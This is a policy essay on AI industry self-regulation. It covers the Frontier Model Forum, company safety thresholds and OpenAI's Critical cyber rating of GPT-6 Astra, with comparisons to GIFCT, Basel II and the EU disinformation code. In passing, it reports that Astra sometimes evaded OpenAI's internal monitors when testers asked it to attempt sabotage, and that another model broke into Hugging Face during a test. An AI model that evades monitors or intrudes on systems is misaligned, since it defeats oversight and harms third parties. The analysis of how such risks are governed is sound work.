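The Forum mostly produces guidance. Its technical reports each cover one part of a safety framework: assessing a model's capabilities, classifying risks and setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, or using outside assessors. Its briefs are shorter and more tentative. One from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep private. External biosafety specialists contributed expertise at the meetings behind this work, but the Forum decides what to publish.

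The Forum's most ambitious recent effort is a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on how much extra capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A shared scale would help a company decide which jailbreaks to fix first. It could also help outsiders compare companies, if the companies published their scores.

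Anyone may comment on the scale until 21 December 2026. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and use those it finds relevant. The open letter on standards bodies would also require the Forum to show how it handled each comment and explain any rejections. The announcement includes praise from five company executives, three of whom sit on the Forum's board.

The Forum's grants have probably done more for independent research than its papers have. Its AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 and now totals $12 million. The Forum says the money came from its four founding companies and four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11.

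One grantee, SecureBio, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. It has 322 questions, many with photographs, and companies, regulators and academics can all use it. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether a model would help someone make a bacterial weapon, and was reviewing them for dangerous details before publication. Both are useful public goods that a single company might not have paid for.

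Control of the fund has moved towards the companies, apparently by accident. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran it at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The fund was meant to support independent tests of AI models, and it now belongs to an association whose board consists of the makers of those models. The Forum plans to spend what remains on narrowly defined projects. Researchers who hope for another grant have a reason to avoid questions that are awkward for the companies, although nobody has shown that the Forum steers money away from such questions.

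### The information-sharing agreement

The agreement of March 2025 is the Forum's most distinctive achievement, because it asks competitors to tell one another things they would normally hide. The Frontier Model Forum sorts what they share into three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. Besides jailbreaks, they include data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data from which a model learns.
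- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A company might pass on who the attackers are, how they got in and what traces they left.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting without human control.

News about dangerous capabilities probably matters most to the public, since everyone could learn of a risk before other companies' models catch up. But companies also have the most reason to keep this news to themselves, because a developer that tells its rivals its new model has become far better at hacking also reveals that it is ahead.

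Only the six members receive the shared information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), which calls this a first step. The brief lists nine permitted uses of the information, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. All nine concern safety or security, so a company should not use a rival's warning to build a more capable product. The brief names no one to check compliance and no penalty for violations.

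The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 disclosed a little about how the agreement works. The Forum reported that members had shared the information the agreement covers, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and better safety procedures. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling biology and computing questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. Three months later it added that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

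These statements omit most of what readers need to judge the scheme. The Forum has not disclosed how many warnings the members exchanged, how quickly they passed them on, or whether any company changed or delayed a model as a result. It gave no example of a dangerous capability that one member had reported to the others. The statements also don't show whether all six members contribute, or whether two or three do most of the sharing while the rest only receive. Because sharing is voluntary, research on self-regulation would predict that kind of free riding.

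The Forum's founding mandate was to share information among companies, governments and other interested groups. So far its information-sharing channel reaches only companies, and the Forum next plans to try it with other AI developers. It intends to build further channels to governments "as needed". Meserole told Congress that members have their own voluntary arrangements with American agencies, so officials may still hear of a danger if the company chooses to tell them.

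### A common front against copying

In April 2026 the public learned from the press of one specific use of the Forum's channels. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter, who said the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models in breach of their terms of service.

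In this technique, called distillation, a developer puts many questions to a powerful model, the "teacher", and trains a "student" model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, a Frontier Model Forum brief from February 2026, describes how outsiders do it covertly. They may, for example, get a model to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, which is much better training material than the answer alone. Each company can see only the questions sent to its own model, so it makes sense for several companies to share what they find.

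The Forum justifies this on safety grounds. The student model acquires the teacher's abilities but not necessarily its safeguards, and if its makers then release it openly, anyone can use it to write malicious software. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by IAPS, a think tank that wants governments to intervene, also treats copying as a security problem and argues that the industry cannot solve it alone. Some of its evidence that Chinese firms are copying models this way comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are the injured parties. That does not make the evidence wrong, but independent confirmation would be useful.

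The commercial motive is just as plain, and it only partly overlaps with the safety motive. A rival that copies a model avoids much of the cost of developing one and can undercut the original on price. If a Chinese company copied an American model and added excellent safeguards, it would still have broken the terms of service, and the Forum's members would still want to stop it. A scheme for detecting copying would also do nothing about a company that trained an equally capable model from scratch and released it with no safeguards, which would be at least as dangerous. The Forum's brief draws a similar line based on permission, since it calls distillation authorised when it takes place inside a company or under a permissive licence.

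So the scheme serves both safety and profit, and where the two diverge it follows profit. This is no reason to object to it, because if stopping copiers keeps dangerous abilities out of careless hands, the public benefits whatever the companies' motives. But the episode is only limited evidence about the information-sharing agreement. It shows that fierce competitors will cooperate through the Forum against a common rival when sharing requires little sacrifice and protects their income. Warning one another about a danger in their own models, at some sacrifice to themselves, would be a much harder test, and there is no public record of their having done so.

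Efforts to stop copying could also lead to entry-barrier capture. If Congress adopted restrictions that the companies had pressed for, and these protected American developers from cheaper competitors while doing little for safety, the case would meet most of Carpenter and Moss's test. The June hearing is weak evidence of this, because the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, raised distillation in his opening statement, before Meserole had spoken, and his committee was already investigating the spread of Chinese models. The Forum had published its brief in February, but a congressman already worried about China would have had little need of it to raise the subject.

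### The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism

The Frontier Model Forum closely resembles an earlier technology industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017 after pressure from the American and European governments, according to Israel Hayom (2024). Four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members now sit on GIFCT's board, either directly (Meta and Microsoft) or through a subsidiary (Google through YouTube, Amazon through Twitch). GIFCT is more useful as evidence of how such a body runs than of what it achieves, because it is hard to know how much terrorist material would have spread without it.

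GIFCT centres on a shared database of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters, calculated from a picture or video, that works like a fingerprint. A company that finds a terrorist video can add its hash to the database, and the other companies can check their users' uploads against it without exchanging the video. GIFCT also coordinates its members' response during an attack. In its annual report, GIFCT (2026) quotes Leslie Miller of YouTube on the "tangible value" of these tools, but Miller chaired GIFCT's board that year.

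At first the four founding companies ran all of GIFCT. Its *About Our Leadership* describes an executive committee of senior people from those companies, which met twice a year to set strategy. The companies took turns chairing it. GIFCT later added an Independent Advisory Committee with members from civil society, governments and international organisations. The advisory committee has no vote, but it can speak publicly through the letter its chair contributes to GIFCT's annual report.

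A human rights impact assessment and the advisory committee both urged GIFCT to open its board to companies other than the founders. GIFCT changed its rules in 2024, and in December 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that its members had elected Discord and Twitch to the board for 2026. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the members can fill up to two seats each year, while Meta, Microsoft and YouTube keep theirs permanently. The outside advice had a limited effect, since the founders can still outvote the newcomers three to two and nobody from outside the industry votes.

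Permanent seats can cause trouble when a founder changes. Twitter kept its seat on GIFCT's board after Elon Musk bought it and it became X. In August 2024 the Sunday Times reported that other members thought X's membership was damaging GIFCT's credibility because the Palestinian militant group Hamas was posting on the platform. BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* repeated the report and said neither X nor GIFCT had responded to requests for comment. X is no longer on the board, and GIFCT's governance page now lists Meta, Microsoft and YouTube as the founding companies and doesn't mention Twitter.

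The AI Forum could easily have the same problem. Each member appoints its own director, so a company that abandoned its safety work would keep its vote until it left or the others found a way to remove it. They would be slow to try, because losing one of six members could cost the Forum perhaps a sixth of its income.

| | The AI Forum | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|
| Member companies | 6 | 39 in November 2025 |
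| Who fills the board | Each member appoints one director | Three founders, plus up to two companies that the members elect |
| Outside advisers | None announced, though the founders promised a board of them in 2023 | A standing committee without a vote |
| What members share | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Fingerprints of terrorist material, and alerts during attacks |

GIFCT's *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025) reports 39 members, which suggests that a sharing scheme run by a few large companies can last and attract many smaller ones. But a company loses nothing by reporting a terrorist's video, because the wrongdoing is someone else's, whereas a jailbreak is a fault in the company's own product. GIFCT is therefore a good precedent for the joint effort against copying, where the culprit is also an outsider, but a weaker precedent for the rest of the agreement.

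### Does sharing secrets require a closed board?

The Forum's defence is that rivals need a safe way to share information. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will bring a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Antitrust law adds to the risk, because competitors who exchange confidential information can look like a cartel. A common agreement backed by lawyers addresses much of this risk at once. Without one, six companies that all wanted to share with each other would need fifteen separate agreements, one for each pair.

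The evidence mostly supports this part of the defence. The founders took twenty months from announcing the Forum to signing the agreement, which suggests that the legal obstacles were real. Legal fees were about a fifth of the Forum's first-year spending, though any new organisation has legal bills. All six members signed, and Bloomberg's sources provide some confirmation, beyond the Forum's own publications, that at least three of them use its channels.

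The need for secrecy does not explain why only companies sit on the board. Independent directors could sign confidentiality agreements, as company directors presumably do. Or they could stay out of the sensitive exchanges and still vote on the budget, the grants, which members to admit and what to publish. The Forum could also release yearly totals of the warnings exchanged in each category without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

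The companies might object that giving any outsider a vote would make them more cautious, and that cautious companies stop sharing when a scheme is voluntary. This is a serious concern about independent directors, though no one has tested it. It doesn't seem to apply to a board of advisers, who would have no vote, and GIFCT has kept both its database and its advisory committee.

The Forum gets 0 out of 2 on who governs it, because its members fill the board, pay the dues and decide what it publishes. It consults outside experts and has asked for public comments on its jailbreak scale, which could support a 1, but those people advise only on particular documents and have no role in running the Forum. The separate standards body that Stan reported three of the founders were planning would not change this grade. GIFCT gets a 1 because it has an advisory committee. The Forum could get the same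 grade by appointing the advisory board that its founders promised in July 2023.

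## Who decides what is too dangerous

A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a company says it must add safeguards or stop. The Forum publishes advice on setting thresholds but leaves the choice to its members, and the Seoul commitments also leave it to the companies. Each company decides how dangerous a model may become, then judges whether its own model has become that dangerous. Large banks have had part of this freedom since 2007, when regulators began letting them estimate how risky their own loans were. Economists have since compared the banks' estimates with what the borrowers did.

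### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Shareholders tend to want less of it, because the same profit spread over less capital gives them a higher return. Regulators therefore set a minimum. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, fixed it at 8 per cent of a bank's assets, adjusted for risk. The adjustment was crude, because a loan to a private company counted in full whether the company was thriving or nearly bankrupt. A bank could therefore take on more risk without needing more capital.

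The Committee wrote Basel II partly to fix this. Large banks needed their national supervisor's approval to use their own models. In the simpler version, the bank estimated only the probability that each corporate borrower would default within a year. The Committee's formula turned that probability into a capital requirement by estimating the bank's losses in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

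For a €1 million loan to a large company, the formula gives these results:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default within a year | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | about €56,000 |
| 1 per cent | about €74,000 |
| 2 per cent | about €92,000 |

The figures assume that the bank would lose 45 per cent of the loan in a default and that the loan runs for two and a half years, which were the formula's standard values. A bank without its own model would need €80,000 for the same loan if the company had no credit rating.

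A bank that puts the chance of default at 0.5 per cent rather than 1 per cent therefore needs about €18,000 less capital, a reduction of a quarter. On €100 billion of similar loans, it would need €1.8 billion less. It can reach the lower estimate without lying, because someone has to decide how many years of data to use, whether to include the last recession, and which borrowers resemble one another. Each choice may be defensible, but a bank that always picks the option that gives a lower estimate will underestimate the chance of default.

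### What the banks' estimates were worth

This seems to be what happened in Germany, where banks moved to the new approach in stages. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used loan-level records to compare loans for which a bank's own model determined the required capital with loans for which it did not. In a working-paper version, they found that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, a large error for loans of this kind. If a bank reported a 1 per cent chance of default and the true chance was 2 per cent, it held €74,000 in capital when the formula would have required €92,000.

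An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, although the banks' models had given them significantly lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew the loans were riskier than they had reported.

The financial crisis could be an innocent explanation, since many loans that a careful banker might have thought sound went bad. But the crisis hit borrowers under both approaches, and it does not explain why, as Behn and colleagues found, banks underreported risk more when they had more to gain from it. Large banks also gained from the change at the expense of smaller ones, most of which could not afford their own models. The study covers only one country, so the size of the error may have differed elsewhere.

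Scholars disagree about whether the banks captured Basel II. *From Failure to Failure* (Lall, 2012) argues that they did, because the largest international banks reached the Basel Committee before other interests had organised and got rules that suited them. *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (Young, 2012) examines the lobbying and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It finds that the banks had excellent access to the Committee, but that the Committee often refused what they asked for. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the banks' interest and intent are fairly clear, but how much of the result they caused is still disputed. The regulators had their own reasons for wanting to replace the 1988 rules.

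This dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. The banks shaded their estimates downward after the rules came into force, and they would have had the same reason to do so if no banker had ever spoken to the Committee. The weakness was that the rules relied on companies' own numbers when lower numbers would save them money.

In December 2017 the Committee agreed to limit the damage by barring banks' models from reducing total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard approach would give. This floor applies to the whole bank, not to single loans, but if it applied to the €1 million loan above, the minimum capital would be €58,000. A bank that reported a 0.5 per cent chance of default would have to hold another €2,000, and one that reported 1 per cent would be unaffected. The floor is therefore rather low, and it came thirteen years after Basel II, with a financial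 crisis in between. In a policy summary written before the Committee agreed the floor, Behn and colleagues argued that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for stability than refining the models further.

Basel II would score 2 out of 2 on who sets the threshold, because public officials wrote the formula, chose the minimum and had to approve each bank's model. Its poor record shows how much a company can still evade such a threshold when it supplies the measurements.

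### One danger, several thresholds

AI companies have more freedom than the banks had. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, chooses which dangers to consider, and decides which test results would show that a model has reached a threshold. Companies are asked to give examples of situations they would find intolerable and to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company has to agree with its decisions.

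Cyberattack shows how this works in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for it.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
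| Who declares it | A group of OpenAI's own leaders, the Safety Advisory Group | The same group |
| What must follow | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for this level |

OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the decisions. The thresholds concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Test scores alone do not settle the group's decision, because the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

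Meta's 2025 framework started with disastrous outcomes and worked backwards to the models that could make them possible. One outcome was a fully automated attack on a large company's network that follows best practice, with every software update installed and more than a password needed to log in. Meta promised to stop developing a model that uniquely made such an outcome possible if Meta could not reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 had a single cyber threshold, which a model would reach by helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026, had no formal cyber threshold but listed hacking as an ability that needed further investigation.

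The same model could therefore have been above one company's threshold, below another's and subject to none at a third. The companies also differ on risks other than hacking. Cohere, the Canadian signatory, leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk that a model could copy itself, because it considers research on them immature. That may be a reasonable scientific judgement, but one would also expect research to be immature when a danger has not yet arrived.

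### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria based on how aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries manage risk. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 if it covered the criterion moderately well, and 100 if it covered it perfectly. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Thresholds fall under "risk analysis and evaluation", one of four equally weighted parts of the assessment.

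| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18 per cent, and every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. A company with such a vague threshold can decide that the word does not apply, whereas a bank that wanted to look safer had to adjust a number that researchers could later compare with actual defaults.

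Stelling and colleagues also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 54 per cent overall and 75 per cent for governance, but only 39 per cent for risk analysis and evaluation. Most companies could improve their governance a great deal by imitating their rivals. They would find much less worth imitating on thresholds, which suggests that even the leading developers don't yet know how to set them well.

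Under several frameworks, developers judge a model's risk partly by what competitors have released. OpenAI's, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI admits it publicly, and that its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible for one company, but if every company had the same clause, the others could end up relaxing their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer.

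The scores measure what companies wrote, so a careless company with a long document can score higher than a careful one with a short document. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. Some of the judgements are debatable, and the ranking depends on the choice of criteria. Meta comes out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that SaferAI, where they worked, helped third-placed G42 with its framework.

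Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational and say that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The median score of 18 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the companies are reckless, but much better evidence that an outsider could not predict from the frameworks when a company would stop.

### The thresholds that governments promised

The 27 countries and the European Union that agreed the ministerial statement at Seoul aimed to develop shared thresholds to complement the companies' own. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

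The countries agreed on two kinds of model ability that could pose severe risks. A model might help people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by manipulating people or copying itself. The announcement did not include large-scale hacking among its examples. The countries were to draw up proposals with companies, academics and civil society for discussion before the next summit, in Paris.

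The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. Its declaration, which Britain and the United States declined to sign, was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. The Seoul promise had been an "ambition" to develop proposals. No office or country was responsible for pursuing it, so governments could easily lose interest when their priorities changed.

Some legislators have since built on the companies' own frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating it, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring signatories to submit frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk.

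Making companies obey their own rules is better than letting them ignore those rules, but it gives them the same sort of incentive that Basel II gave banks. If crossing a threshold can bring a fine, a company has reason to prefer a high or vague threshold to a low and exact one. That incentive is a reason to watch how companies revise their frameworks, but it is not evidence of capture. Such evidence would have to include signs that the companies had pressed legislators to use the frameworks in place of public thresholds.

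### OpenAI reaches its own limit

OpenAI's cyber threshold was tested in practice in the summer of 2026. When the company published its framework in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, called the Critical cyber threshold "extremely high".

About sixteen months later, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model called Astra. On the night of 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model could act on its own.

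OpenAI already had another reason to be careful, because a different unreleased model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. In response, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

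On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the main evidence:

- In tests on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, Astra found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.
- It broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- It combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

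Two days later, and only 27 days after the first announcement, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, the company limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how you read the framework, which required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI can argue that it roughly complied, since it paused the work that fell short, held back the biggest training run until new safety and security requirements were in place on 28 August, and declared the threshold crossed only once it had safeguards to announce. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it.

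On a stricter reading, OpenAI did not halt development, since smaller-scale work continued throughout August, and it attributed the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, not to Astra's rating. The promised update was also missing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, and the 1 September announcement linked to the 2025 version.

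The stricter reading seems closer to the framework's wording, though OpenAI's conduct fits much of the framework's purpose. The company reported an unwelcome result within a day and accepted delay and expense. But the halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies its own standard, and no outsider had the authority to decide that the safeguards were inadequate.

That authority would have mattered because the evidence on the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters would stop some of the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the framework gives no figure for what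 is sufficient. A regulator might have reached the same conclusion or required a higher refusal rate, such as 99 per cent.

### What the British test confirmed

In December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published strong evidence that the rating was right. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI tested the models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier AISI networks, this one had no deliberate weakness for a model to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with a security firm and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

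| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | none | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no defenders were trying to stop the models and a configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

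Irregular, another outside tester, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's success rate on hard hacking challenges was 39 per cent, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". OpenAI did not use the Elite result to keep Astra below the Critical threshold, although it could have, because the framework does not define "many" systems or say how well defended they must be.

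In this case a company measured its own model honestly, unlike many of the German banks. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure also fits the lower rating, High, that OpenAI had given it. But a developer's incentives differ somewhat from a bank's. A frightening cyber rating can delay a product, but it also shows customers how capable the product is, and OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the rating. Honesty will be harder when a company has to report a result that would keep an expensive model off the market for a year.

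AISI's test also does not settle whether OpenAI had set the threshold in the right place. The model that broke into Hugging Face was not rated Critical, since Astra was the first to get that rating. The break-in caused far less damage than OpenAI counts as severe harm, but it suggests that models can do real harm well below the top threshold. Zero Energy, a company network that follows many of the best practices in cyber defence, also looks much like the one in Meta's disaster scenario. OpenAI treated the ability to break into such networks as a reason for more safeguards before release. Under Meta's 2025 framework, it could have been a reason to stop development if Meta judged that it could not reduce the risk.

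### Did only the developers know enough?

The best defence of company thresholds is that nobody else could have written them. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, when government AI institutes were just starting and few people outside the developers had studied the most capable models closely. A legislature writing a threshold then would probably have used something easy to count, such as the computing power used in training, which is only loosely related to whether a model can hack. OpenAI's framework described Critical hacking ability in terms that its staff could still apply in 2026.

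Outsiders have also misjudged the pace of progress. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the Zero Energy test that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Constantin. A government threshold based on AISI's expectations might have gone out of date as quickly as OpenAI's.

This defence justifies letting developers write the first thresholds, but it weakens each year. AISI can now build a demanding test and run a company's models on it, and governments can learn from several years of published frameworks. Most importantly, knowing what a model can do is different from deciding how much danger the public should accept. Developers may well know best how often Astra can break into a network, but they have no special knowledge of whether people who will never use it should bear the risk that it breaks into their hospital.

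Despite its faults, Basel II separated these questions. Officials decided how bad a year a bank had to survive, and the banks estimated how their loans would perform. For AI, governments could similarly define the unacceptable outcome, such as a publicly available model that will break into well-defended networks for anyone who asks, while companies propose the tests. The German evidence suggests that outsiders would then have to repeat some of the tests themselves, because a company that supplies all the measurements can make even a good threshold ineffective. Governments would also have to revise the definition much faster than the Basel Committee added its floor.

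The Seoul commitments get 1 out of 2 on who sets the threshold. Under them, companies agree to seek outside input, explain their choices and publish thresholds clear enough for others to tell if they are breached. OpenAI's was clear enough for AISI to compare its own results with it. The score is generous because consultation is required only "as appropriate", companies can move their thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. A stricter marker could fairly give a 0 based on the typical framework rather than OpenAI's.

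## What companies report about themselves

OpenAI announced within a day that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, although the Seoul commitments set no deadline for such disclosures. A company that can choose when to disclose can also disclose nothing, or publish many figures that are of no use. The European Union had this problem between 2018 and 2021, when it let internet platforms report on their own efforts against disinformation.

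### Europe's disinformation code

In April 2018 the European Commission asked platforms and advertisers to write a code of practice on disinformation, and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were disappointing. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and several advertising associations signed the code that autumn. Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The signatories promised to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, label political adverts, remove fake accounts, help users find reliable information and give researchers data. Before they signed, a "sounding board" of media groups, fact-checkers and academics objected that the code contained no measurable objectives, so nobody could monitor progress.

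The sounding board was right. Facebook, Google and Twitter sent the Commission monthly reports from January to May 2019, in the run-up to that year's European elections, and the signatories wrote longer self-assessments in the autumn. They supplied plenty of numbers, such as the 2.19 billion fake accounts Facebook disabled worldwide in the first quarter of 2019. But nobody could tell from this figure how many fake accounts were left, how many Europeans had seen their posts, or whether Facebook had become better at catching them or had more to catch. Twitter counted the accounts it had "challenged", for instance by asking the owner to confirm a phone number, so its figures were not comparable with Facebook's.

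In its September 2020 assessment, the Commission gave the code some credit for making platforms' policies more visible. It also found that companies applied the code unevenly across services and countries, without shared definitions, that the commitments had gaps, and that a self-regulatory code had built-in limits. There were no common indicators of success, and researchers could not get enough data to work out their own. In *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021), the European Court of Auditors concluded that the code had given the Commission a framework for talking to the platforms but had failed to hold them accountable.

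The signatories rewrote the code in June 2022, following detailed guidance from the Commission. The new version had 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. The largest platforms had to report every six months, using a common template with figures for each country. The signatories also agreed to develop measures of how much disinformation users encountered. In a 2023 pilot covering three countries, the company TrustLab made a comparison between services that four years of counting deleted accounts had not produced, and found that disinformation was easier to discover on Twitter than on the five other services it tested.

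The last step, which took effect in July 2025, was to tie the code to the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Signing remains voluntary, and Twitter had already left in 2023. But a very large platform that signs must now pay an independent auditor to check every year whether it keeps its commitments under the code, and the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act itself. In January 2025, before the link took effect, Google told the Commission that it would drop the code's fact-checking commitments, which it considered unsuitable for its services. Google may have been right, but the timing suggests that companies promise more when nobody is going to check whether they comply.

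Moving from a code that the platforms wrote and assessed themselves to one with outside audits took almost seven years, even with continuous pressure from the Commission. The Seoul commitments have less institutional support than the 2018 code did. They have no reporting calendar or template, and no institution is responsible for collecting the reports and criticizing them.

### Which companies published a framework

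The Seoul commitments set one deadline, for each company to publish its safety framework by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's public list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is the closest thing to an official register. The table shows the status as of December 2025.

| Signatory | Safety framework | First published | In time for Paris? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | September 2023 | Yes |
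| OpenAI | Yes | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | May 2024, just before the Seoul summit | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | July 2024 | Yes |
| Naver | Yes | Summer 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | February 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Draft only |
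| Nvidia | Yes | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing AI governance | | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Only a framework for AI that runs on its devices | | No |
| Inflection AI | No | | No |
| Mistral AI | No | | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | | No |
| Zhipu.ai (China) | No | | No |
| MiniMax (China) | No | | No |
| 01.ai (China) | No | | No |

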